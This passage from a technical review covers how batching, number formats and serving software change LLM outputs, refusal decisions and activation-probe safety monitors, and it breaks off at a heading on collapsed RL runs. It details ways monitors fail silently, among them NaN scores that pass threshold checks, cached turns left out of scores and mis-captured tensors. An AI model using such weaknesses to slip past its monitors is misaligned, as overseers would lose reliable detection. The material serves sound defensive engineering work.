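Averaging would not remove a systematic difference, such as one caused by the shared scales of some 8-bit formats. These tests show no clear sign of a systematic difference between BF16 and FP32. For the Llama-based reasoning model, the average over the six settings was 1.2 points lower in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24 (with 64 samples), but 1.0 point higher on MATH500.

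### Steady scores and changed answers

A mean score can also hide changes that cancel out. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems through two models, both larger than those in the twelve-setting sweep. They used greedy decoding in SGLang with its standard settings, and sent the requests 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with changed text | 790 | 484 |
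| Problems with a changed answer | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

The best and worst scores differ by only four problems for each model. When the text changed, the answer also changed in about 4% of cases for the Qwen model and 3% for the Llama model. Most of the other changed texts presumably reached the same number in different words. In SGLang's deterministic mode, neither the text nor the answers changed with the load.

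Benchmark scores change less than individual answers do, because some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. If each change is equally likely to go either way, d changes typically shift the number of correct answers by about √d. A hundred changes on a 10,000-question test would typically shift the score by about 0.1 percentage points, while four changes on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, would shift it by about 6.7 points.

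Du and colleagues found an extreme case with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems. Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether the answer was correct on 19 problems, but accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%, because 9 problems were correct only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The model was given a bare prompt, without the chat format it was trained on. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its chat format, accuracy was 66% and correctness changed on only 2% of problems. The 19% may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with the bare prompt more than typical use.

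Programs with different text can also work equally well. For the same Qwen model on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, only 26% of the programs matched token for token in the two formats, but 98% of the problems had the same test result.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, propose a measure of the per-question differences that mean accuracy can hide. For every pair of settings, they calculate the share of questions the model gets right in one and wrong in the other, then average over the pairs. The measure works for any model, but their rates may not carry over to ordinary language models because they studied diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, accuracy was the same to four decimal places on different GPUs, but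 correctness differed on 0.6% of the questions.

Changes that cancel out are mostly harmless for ranking two models on a large benchmark. They matter more to someone studying which questions a model fails, choosing training examples by whether the model solved them, or checking whether a new version broke something that used to work. They also matter in safety testing, where a single harmful reply may be enough to count as a finding.

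### Refusals when the batch changes

A model that refuses a dangerous request processed alone might comply when the same request is part of a batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this question. All four used greedy decoding, mostly in vLLM with FP16 weights.

The first study covered three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored results. Three of the six kinds of prompt concerned safety: harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and questions designed to expose social bias. The other three were controls that tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Without the controls, a changed refusal might only mean that batching changes all kinds of text.

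At first, safety labels seemed more sensitive to serving conditions than labels on the controls. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of safety labels changed when the serving conditions changed, compared with 0.14% of control labels. In a smaller repeat, with prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. One reviewer read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the scoring program had missed one of the refusals. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. This nearly eliminates the original gap with the controls, whose rate was 0.14%, although the two figures come from different scoring methods.

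The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 results. Overall, safety labels were no more likely to change than control labels (they changed 0.94 times as often). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The study detected no relation between this share and the method used to align a model (to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones), but 15 models are too few to rule one out.

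The best predictor of changes between refusal and compliance was how often a model's text changed, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a refusal can't turn into compliance unless the text changes. But counting changed texts takes much less work than judging refusals, so an operator can use the count to decide which models need closer testing.

The third study kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. Across 14,250 results, Kadadekar found no overall effect from the other requests, but the study could easily have missed a small one. The test could only detect a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more, nearly 30 times the corrected rate from the first study, and he could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

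The studies disagree about the direction of the changes:

| Study | Toward refusal or a safer answer | Toward compliance or a less safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| First, three models | 18 | 26 |
| Second, 15 models | 159 | 81 |
| Third, varied neighbors | 3 | 28 |

If batching only added noise, the two directions should be about equally common. The second and third rows are too uneven for independent random changes, but these changes probably aren't independent. The second study compared each prompt across batch sizes from 1 to 32, so a prompt that got an unusual reply at one batch size could count several times in the same direction. The 31 changes in the third study come from three conditions and may involve the same few prompts.

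Scoring errors could also bias the counts. The second study relied on automatic pattern matching, which produced many false alarms in the first. The paper describes the third study's scoring as pattern matching in one place and as a language-model judge in another. The two largest imbalances point in opposite directions, so the figures don't support a general claim that batching makes models either less safe or more cautious.

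The fourth study gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 cases from the first study in which a label had appeared to change, this time on an H100. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while none changed with batch-invariant kernels. Some of the 22 label changes may again be refusals in different words, but that can't explain why all 25 text changes disappeared. On this setup, the differences came from kernels that compute differently for different batches.

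Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had changed before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change. The three models in the first and fourth studies have at most 3 billion parameters, and a single reviewer decided which changes were real, with nobody checking those decisions. No study covers very large models, models spread over several GPUs, or random sampling. FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16, so the same models' refusals might change more often in BF16.

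Long chains of reasoning before a refusal could also raise the rate, because rounding can change the text at more tokens. None of these studies tested this.

For the small models tested, the average refusal rate measured on one serving path should be a good guide to the rate on another, but the outcome for a single borderline prompt is less certain. A single greedy run, at any batch size, can't establish that a model always refuses a particular request. Kadadekar ranks batching below quantization (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits) as a safety concern and recommends testing quantization first.

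### What an evaluation should record

Many published scores come with the model's name, the temperature and little else. To repeat a run, or to understand why a repeat gave a different result, another researcher would need to know:

- the exact weights, the inference engine and its version, and any kernels chosen by hand;
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model was split across them;
- the number formats of the weights, the activations and the KV cache;
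- the batch size or number of simultaneous requests, and whether prefix caching, chunked prefill or speculative decoding was on;
- the temperature, random seed, length limit and number of samples per question;
- every reply and its score, so that others can compare individual questions.

Khan and R cite a comparison of five inference engines, with the same weights and hardware, in which the choice of engine alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Unless the test was very small, that seems too large a difference for rounding alone to explain. Different default settings or prompt formats may have contributed.

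Two extra runs that take little compute would make a reported score much easier to interpret. The first repeats the evaluation exactly. If it gives different text, something other than the batch or the hardware is varying, and comparisons between settings will be unreliable until the researcher finds out what. The second uses a different load or batch size. The useful results are the two mean scores, the number of texts that changed, the number of answers that changed, and how many answers changed in each direction. For refusals, Kadadekar's recommended protocol adds testing at the batch size used in deployment, including ordinary questions as controls, and checking the automatic scoring of changed cases.

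Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the mean accuracy, the average reply length and error bars. If a researcher can do only one greedy run, they recommend FP32 or their LayerCast method, which uses less memory. Even a repeatable greedy score on 30 problems depends partly on chance, because it rests on one answer per problem. Running two models under identical settings doesn't remove chance from the comparison either, because their near-ties occur in different places.

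Users of a hosted model can't record most of this because they don't know the hardware or what else is in the batch, and the provider may change the software without notice. Zhao and colleagues cite repeated tests by Atıl and colleagues in which every hosted model's output varied under supposedly deterministic settings. The gap between the best and worst possible results was as much as 70%, but this appears to combine the most and least favorable answers to each question from different runs, so actual runs would differ by less. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs and provides a field called system_fingerprint to help users track changes on its side. The field is worth saving with each reply, but it identifies the provider's configuration and doesn't show how busy the server was when it handled the request.

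## Activation monitors under changed serving settings

Activations can change even when the generated text stays the same, so comparing saved replies can miss changes in an activation monitor's input. Whether such a change matters depends on how close the monitor's score is to its flagging threshold.

### From activations to a verdict

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes a token's hidden state x at one layer, a list of d numbers, and computes a score

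s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. The probe flags the text if s is above a threshold τ. If another serving path changes the hidden state by e, the score changes by

δ = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d·e_d

and the verdict changes only if τ lies between the old score and the new one. A verdict therefore has a margin, as the choice of a token does. Here it is the distance from s to τ.

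Over many requests, the share of verdicts that flip is roughly the density of scores around the threshold multiplied by the average size of δ. Suppose 2% of requests score within one point of the threshold on either side, which is a density of about 1% per point. If scores change by 0.05 points on average, about 0.05% of verdicts will flip. A probe that separates its two classes well has few scores near the threshold, so it tolerates more noise than a probe for a harder distinction.

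Monitors usually combine the scores of many tokens. One common method is a moving average, in which each new average is half the latest token's score and half the previous average. If the errors in different tokens' scores are independent, averaging reduces their typical size by about 42%. Other probes use the highest token score, so that a long harmless text can't dilute a short harmful passage. Whether these probes flag a text may then depend on the rounding error in a single token's score.

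### Probes in production

Laboratories use probes because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the deployment of such probes in the public versions of Google's Gemini. The probes it studies take only the user's input. One arrangement uses two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone.

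Anthropic's early work also covered prompts only. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared probes at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a production monitor has to let nearly all harmless requests through. The later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also monitors the reply while the model writes it. A linear probe scores every exchange, and a high score triggers a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

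In both designs, a small change near the first threshold usually affects only whether a second model checks the text, but a change near the final threshold can stop a reply. The Gemini probes depend only on text the user supplied, while the Claude probe also depends on text the model has just generated, and this difference matters more for numerical noise.

### The same probes in different batches and formats

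*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether a probe trained under one serving setting works under another. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in FP32, BF16 and FP16. Khatri recorded hidden states at four depths and four positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of a greedy reply.

The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or ordinary. Some were linear and others were small neural networks. Khatri trained each one on activations from batches of 4 in a single format, then ran it on activations from the other settings. There were 768 probes, not counting those for Gemma in FP16, which failed for a separate reason.

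Most runs used L4 GPUs. The two larger models didn't fit on an L4 in FP32, so their FP32 runs used an A100. For these models, comparisons between FP32 and another format therefore also involve a change of GPU. Comparisons between batch sizes don't have this problem.

This is how far the hidden state at the last prompt token typically moved, as a share of its own length:

| Difference between the runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
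|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in BF16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Batch size, in FP16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | run failed |
| Batch size, in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| FP32 against BF16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |

The BF16 changes are about eight times the FP16 changes, as expected given that BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits. Changing the batch size within BF16 also moved Gemma's hidden state 1.1 times as far as switching from FP32 to BF16 did. If the FP32 run is nearly exact, its difference from a BF16 run comes from one set of BF16 rounding errors, while the difference between two BF16 runs comes from two sets. Independent errors would make the second difference about 1.4 times the first, so the two BF16 runs probably share some of their errors.

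Khatri also tested whether larger batches push activations steadily in one direction. If they did, the distance between batches of 4 and 16 would be about the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. In all 224 comparisons outside FP32, the three distances were instead roughly equal, as if the rounding errors at each batch size were independent. A probe's scores should therefore not rise or fall steadily as a server gets busier, at least on this software. The errors also grew little with depth, and were typically 1.6 times as large in the deeper layers as in the third.

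The probes in this study were stable mainly because few examples scored close to the threshold. The high dimension of the hidden state also gives a probe some protection. If a 1% change were spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 dimensions, only about a sixty-fourth of it would lie along the probe's direction. The protection was probably weaker in practice, because the actual errors were larger in directions where the activations vary more, and a probe is likely to use those directions.

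### When the text changes too

Khatri recovered the generated tokens from saved logits, so the study can separate a change in the arithmetic from a change in the text. These are the results when only the batch size changed:

| Format | First generated token differed | 20th token differed | Verdicts flipped at the prompt | Verdicts flipped at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
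| FP16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a quarter of BF16 replies have diverged by the 20th token, about 1.4% of tokens flip, and the FP16 figure implies a rate of about 0.2%. These rates are close to the 1.0% and 0.14% implied by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's token counts for a much smaller model. At 1.4% per token, about 94% of 200-token replies would diverge, so a monitor that scores long replies would almost always score different text on different runs.

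A different token changes the activations far more than rounding does. In the third layer, the distance between two runs' activations was typically about 0.3% of the vector's length when both runs were processing the same token and about 100% when the tokens differed.

The next table combines all the changes in batch size and format, and shows how often the same probe gave a different verdict on the two runs. The last column shows the average change in accuracy on the same examples.

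| Token the probe used | All verdicts | Where the text matched | Where the text diverged | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th of the reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th of the reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the 20th token, about 96% of the flips came from the fifth of replies that had diverged. The steep rise in the fourth column exaggerates how quickly diverged text becomes a problem for the probe. Khatri counts a reply as diverged if its tokens differed at any recorded position, but only a third of the diverging replies had separated by the 5th token. If nearly all the flips at the 5th token came from this third, their flip rate was already about 11%. The rise comes mostly from more replies having diverged as they get longer.

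The small rate in matching text may also include some undetected divergence, since two runs could, for example, differ at the 7th token and agree again at the 10th.

In both of these tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt. A spam message is still spam however the model continues it, so when two runs disagree, one verdict must be wrong. When a monitor looks for harmful replies, two different verdicts may both be correct, because one continuation may contain dangerous instructions and the other a refusal. The 12.9% is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of such a monitor.

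Most chat services sample tokens at random, so the same question gets different answers even without rounding differences. Changes to the text caused by rounding matter more when someone expects the same output again, as in greedy benchmark runs or the replay of an incident.

### Why accuracy hides the flips

Most flips don't show up in accuracy because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in benchmark scores. On the 1,066 film reviews in the test set, a flip rate of 2.76% means about 29 changed verdicts, while an accuracy change of 0.31 points means a net change of only about three correct verdicts. In Khatri's results, the flip rate was about twice the net change in accuracy at the prompt and about nine times the net change at the 20th token.

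The flips were also balanced between the two classes, with 6,671 verdicts moving one way at the 20th token and 6,813 the other. The probes ranked examples about as well as before. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, changed by at most 0.05 percentage points on average. An operator can therefore expect the monitor to catch about as much as it did in testing. The flip rate is the more relevant measure for explaining why the same request triggered the monitor one day and passed the next.

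Changing only the batch size flipped none of the 201,960 verdicts in the FP32 runs. This result covers only the kernels used in those runs. Gemma's FP32 activations did change in their last bits, but far too little to affect a verdict or a token.

Changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 2.1% of the model's first generated tokens but only 0.14% of probe classifications, although both were computed from the same prompt activations. Tokens flipped more often because the top two of more than 100,000 candidates often have nearly equal scores, while a spam probe's score is seldom close to its decision threshold.

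### Numbers too large for the format

Gemma-3-4B failed in FP16 because its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. At every batch size and on every dataset, all logits and all hidden states recorded from the 17th layer onward were NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity). Khatri cites earlier user reports that traced the problem to the way Gemma scales its token vectors, combined with large weights after its normalization steps.

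The problem is FP16's range rather than its precision, since BF16 has fewer mantissa bits and handles these activations without trouble. Exceeding that range can also turn a monitor's score into NaN. In standard floating-point arithmetic, testing whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so a program that flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold would pass any text with a NaN score, with no error message. An engineer can prevent this by checking that the score is finite and treating a failed check as an alarm.

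### How far the results reach

Misuse is harder to classify than sentiment or spam. A request to find a security flaw may look much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the engineer responsible for fixing it, so more scores will fall near the threshold. Khatri used small batches, short prompts and dense models, and didn't test continuous batching, models split across GPUs, or mixture-of-experts models, in which switching to a different expert can change the hidden state much more than ordinary rounding does. The flip counts cover only the final layer and probes trained on FP32 activations.

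The study is too small to show what happens at very strict thresholds. A threshold that flags 0.05% of traffic, like the overall rate in Anthropic's system, would flag fewer than one of the 1,066 reviews on average. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of positive examples that the probes caught changed by at most 0.34 percentage points on average, but this is another aggregate that can stay nearly constant while individual decisions flip.

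Suppose the number of requests above a given score halves with each additional point. The density of scores at the threshold is then about 69% of the flagged share per point. If scores change by 0.05 points between runs, the number of flipped verdicts will be about 3.5% of the number of flags, however high the threshold is. Flips would be a very small share of traffic but still noticeable to the people who review flagged cases. In practice, the number of requests may fall faster or slower than this as the score rises, so an operator would have to measure the rate.

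Khatri also trained each probe only once, so there is no baseline for how often a probe's outputs change with the random seed used in training. Changing the seed might change the outputs more often than changing the serving setting does.

### Capturing the right activations

All of this assumes that the probe gets the hidden states it was trained to use. Software in a serving engine can give it the wrong ones, which causes much larger errors than rounding does.

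Several tools now extract activations from these engines. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that saves selected internal states while vLLM generates text as usual. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes on live requests, and also explains two pitfalls in vLLM.

Continuous batching can lead a monitor to assign activations to the wrong request. Suppose a step decodes one token of request A, which already has 150 tokens in the cache, and prefills the next 512 tokens of request B. Each layer receives a single table with 513 rows, one for A and the rest for B. On the next step, the rows may belong to other requests. A monitor that mixed up the rows could stop A's reply because of a score computed on B's text. Undercurrent uses the scheduler's records at each step to work out which request and position every row belongs to.

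Monitoring code can also read the wrong tensor. Probes usually take the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. For speed, vLLM's Llama-type layers postpone the last addition and combine it with the next layer's normalization, so each layer returns two tensors. The first contains only the output of the layer's feed-forward part. Code that takes only this tensor gets a vector with the right size and plausible values, but not the one the probe was trained on. Adding the two tensors gives the residual stream.

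To catch such mistakes, Undercurrent's developers run tiny models with random weights in both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, in FP32, and require the captured vectors to agree to within one part in a thousand. Taking the wrong tensor would produce an error about as large as the vector itself. Rounding error in FP32 is well below the tolerance, but in BF16 it could make a correct capture fail. The library passed on one GPU with one version of vLLM. Its vLLM support is still experimental and can't use CUDA graphs, a common optimization that replays recorded GPU operations, because the replay skips the code that captures activations.

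Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner Pro*, found similar faults in SGLang. Their classifier isn't a safety monitor. It uses a coding agent's hidden states to decide which lines of a program's output the agent should keep in its context. But it needs the same thing from the engine, one hidden state for every token of a given passage, and SGLang failed to supply it in three situations:

- With chunked prefill, the engine returned hidden states only for the last chunk of a long prompt, labeled with the wrong positions.
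- With prefix caching, it skipped tokens whose keys and values were already in the cache. The cache doesn't hold hidden states, so those tokens had none.
- When only some requests in a batch had asked for hidden states, the list of results was shorter than the list of requests, and the program crashed.

The crash is the least dangerous of these because someone will notice it. With a shortened tensor, the probe still returns a valid score, but the score covers only part of the text. A probe that uses only the last prompt token would be unaffected, but one that averages over the prompt or takes the highest token score could miss the harmful part. In a long conversation, the earlier turns are usually cached and would therefore be left out of the score. Someone who sent the same prompt twice might also get a lower score the second time, when most of it was cached.

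Wang and colleagues fixed the caching problem by letting the caller specify the first token for which it needs hidden states. The engine then reuses the cache only up to that token and recomputes the rest. An operator could also store the probe's running score alongside the cache, which takes one number if the score is a moving average.

They tested the other fixes on 48 prompts of up to 24,000 tokens, with Transformers as the reference. The hidden states had the right shape for one prompt before the fixes and for all 48 afterward, with a median per-token cosine similarity of 0.997. That is good enough for many purposes, but two vectors of equal length with this similarity differ by about 8% of their length, several times the batch-size noise in Khatri's study. The lowest similarity was 0.33, at which the difference between two such vectors is longer than either vector.

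Wang and colleagues attribute the low values to BF16 rounding in different kernels. Rounding alone seems unlikely to turn a vector that far. Both their models use mixture-of-experts layers, so different expert choices may have enlarged some differences. A fault may also remain. They didn't report an FP32 comparison, which would help separate these explanations.

They also convert the hidden states to FP16 before sending them out of the engine, which halves the amount of data. For a model like Gemma-3-4B, this conversion could overflow even if the model itself runs correctly in BF16. The monitor would then fail while the replies still looked normal.

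### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A probe can also fail on generated text even without numerical error, because the model uses its hidden states differently during decoding than when it processes the prompt. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated two sets of hidden-state directions shared by many tasks, one from the last token of the prompt and the other from tokens generated during decoding. They removed each set from the model's activations during decoding and measured accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests.

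Removing 48 directions from the decoding set lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average. Removing the same number from the prompt set changed it by 0.2 points, about the same as removing random directions. There was a similar gap for steering vectors, which engineers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. The vectors that worked best on prompt activations were often not the best in generation. Rankings from prompt activations correlated with the results on new generated text at −0.37 to 0.17, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for rankings from decoding.

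Shao and colleagues describe this as a difference between prefill and decoding, but their experiment doesn't show that the KV cache causes it, because they compare different tokens. The prefill vector always comes from the end of the prompt, and the decoding vectors come from the reply. Running the finished reply through prefill should produce nearly the same vectors as decoding. Ong and colleagues, for example, found that the large entries of the hidden state hardly changed between prefill and decoding after 2,000 tokens.

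Kernels with exact rounding would not fix a mismatch between the kind of token a probe was trained on and the kind it scores. Training the probe on the kind of token it will score addresses this, but may not restore full accuracy. In Khatri's study, linear probes for film reviews on Llama averaged 87.4% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 75.4% at the 20th generated token, although each was trained for its own position. By the 20th token, the hidden state reflects the continuation more and the review less.

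### Probes that go stale

Changing the weights can also make activation monitors fail. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them on updated versions of the models without retraining them. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a model should refuse. The updates included quantization and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. QLoRA trains that addition on top of a 4-bit model.

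| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, several methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, applied separately | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Comparing the two middle rows also tests the serving path. If W is the original weight matrix and BA the trained addition, an engine can compute Wx and BAx separately and add them, or compute (W + BA)x in one step. The results are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. Over 720 matched pairs, the median difference in AUROC was zero, and there were only three pairs in which one probe lost at least 0.05 and the other didn't, so nearly all the loss in AUROC came from the new weights. AUROC doesn't measure whether individual verdicts changed, so this result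 is consistent with Khatri's finding that a few verdicts change while the ranking holds.

The quantization result is reassuring, with the same qualification. Duan's figures for strict thresholds combine all the updates. For probes that detect harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 points. The 10-point figure is noisy because each test had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms. Still, it shows that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a much larger drop in detection at the low false-positive rates production monitors use.

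Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and 57% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes on the model's replies lost more than probes on its prompts (0.082 against 0.030).

Most of the information the probes needed was still in the updated models. In a sample of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabeled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, all 111 stale probes in the repair test recovered at least half of the loss or got back above 0.70, which was the criterion for success.

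Such a map works because fine-tuning moves the activations in a consistent way. The rounding noise in Khatri's study has no consistent direction, so no such map can be learned for it. So if a probe's scores have shifted in the same direction on most of a fixed set of texts, the cause is more likely to be a change of weights, a capture fault or a systematic effect of shared scales than a new reduction order.

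### Scoring live or re-reading the finished text

A monitor can score each token's activations as the model generates a reply, or score them afterward by running the finished text through the model again in a single prefill.

Live scoring adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. They use a rule of thumb to estimate that running the model itself takes about 54 billion. Live scoring can also stop a harmful reply before the user has all of it, though vLLM finishes its current step first and will usually generate at least one more token after the probe raises an alarm.

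The drawback is that live scores depend on every detail of the path that computed the activations, including the batch the request joined. Load can also affect the scores, because Khatri's library by default discards the oldest waiting activations when a probe running alongside generation can't keep up. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, it discarded about half the activations. The alternative setting kept them all but halved the speed of generation.

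Re-reading avoids these problems if the operator always uses the same hardware, format and batch shape. It also matches how developers often collect training data, by passing complete texts through the model and saving the activations. But it requires another pass over the reply, and the result comes too late to block text the user has already seen. If the reply is still in the engine's prefix cache, the engine could also skip the tokens the monitor needs.

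Khatri recommends re-reading, batch-invariant decoding or measuring the monitor's own flip rate. Re-reading can make the verdict on a given text repeatable, but replies with matching text accounted for only about 4% of the flips at the 20th token. The rest came from runs that had produced different texts, which would still get different scores when re-read. Of the three options, only batch-invariant decoding would address those flips, because it keeps the text from changing with the batch.

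An investigator may only need a repeatable verdict on the saved text, but a monitor meant for prevention has to run live. An operator could do both by running a live probe on all traffic and rechecking the saved text of replies that score near the threshold, as existing systems already do when they send uncertain cases to a larger model.

This arrangement depends on a probe trained on prefilled replies also working on live decoding activations, and none of these studies tested that. Khatri compared prompts only with prompts and decoding only with decoding. For dense models in BF16, the rate at which verdicts flip between prefill and decoding is probably close to the small rate found for matching text. It could be higher for models with 8-bit attention or approximate recurrent prefill, where prefill and decoding differ systematically. Measuring it would require saving a few thousand replies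 with their original decoding activations, running a prefill of the same tokens, and counting the verdicts that change in each direction.

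## Reinforcement learning as a test of whether two engines run the same model

Developers already run huge numbers of decoded replies back through prefill when they train language models by reinforcement learning, though they compare token probabilities instead of probe verdicts. In each training step, an inference engine such as vLLM writes replies, called rollouts, to a set of questions. A program scores each reply, for example by checking the final answer to a math problem. A separate training engine then processes the finished replies in parallel, calculates the probability of every token, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The inference engine then loads the new weights and writes the next set of replies.

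Both engines have the same weights when they process a reply, so they should give each token the same probability. In the experiments of Ke and colleagues, one step produced 512 replies of up to 10,240 tokens, allowing up to 5.2 million comparisons. The engines' software and kernels also differ, so comparing the probabilities tests whether two implementations of a model agree closely enough to be treated as the same model.

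### From one token to a whole reply

Let q be the probability the inference engine gave a token when it chose it, and p the probability the training engine gives the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap as

δ = log p − log q

so the ratio p/q equals e^δ. If q is 0.50 and p is 0.49, the gap is −0.02 and the ratio is 0.98.

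Most differences in log-probability are tiny, but exact agreement is unusual. Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps with standard engines, and only 1.0% to 47.7% of the rollout tokens had bit-for-bit equal log-probabilities in the inference engine and the trainer. The range was still only 9.9% to 63.9% when they used SGLang's deterministic mode and gave the trainer batch-invariant operations, which left the two sides with different kernels.

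A few gaps between the two engines are large. In one greedy reply from Qwen3-8B, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the reply's ratio is the product of its token ratios. The table shows the reply's ratio if every token's ratio is 0.999, and its typical distance from 1 if each token's ratio is randomly 0.999 or 1.001.

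| Tokens in the reply | Every ratio is 0.999 | Random mixture of 0.999 and 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 10% |

Real gaps are partly biased in one direction because the inference engine chose the tokens. Suppose rounding doubles a rare token's probability half the time and halves it the other half. The engine will pick that token four times as often when its probability is doubled as when it is halved, so 80% of the rare tokens in the replies will be ones whose probability was doubled. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, derive this bias from a model of random logit errors. They also show that if no logit changes by more than ε, the gap is at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.002 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.198 for one with a probability of 1%, so the risk of a large gap is mostly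 in unlikely tokens.

Small per-token differences add up over a long reply. In Ke and colleagues' comparison of vLLM with Hugging Face's software, described earlier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 0.00065 per token and its replies averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the average log-probability gap for a whole reply was about 3.7. The training engine therefore assigned a typical reply (by geometric mean) a probability about 39 times lower than the engine that generated it did.

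### Why the update is biased

The correct training update is an average over replies that the training engine would generate. In practice, the replies come from the inference engine, so some appear too often and others too rarely.

A choice between two tokens, A and B, shows the effect. Suppose the training engine gives each a probability of 50% and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling A pushes its logit up by 0.5, and sampling B pushes it down by 0.5. With equal sampling the pushes cancel, as they should, since neither token is better. If the inference engine instead samples A 51% of the time, the average push is

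0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01

and training favors A for no reason except rounding. If both tokens earn −1, the push reverses and A becomes less likely.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this push the drift. It moves the trainer toward the inference engine's probabilities after a promising opening and away from them after a mistake. The bias from one step is small, but the inference engine then loads the new weights, its rounding again differs from the trainer's, and the next step adds another push.

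### Runs that collapsed

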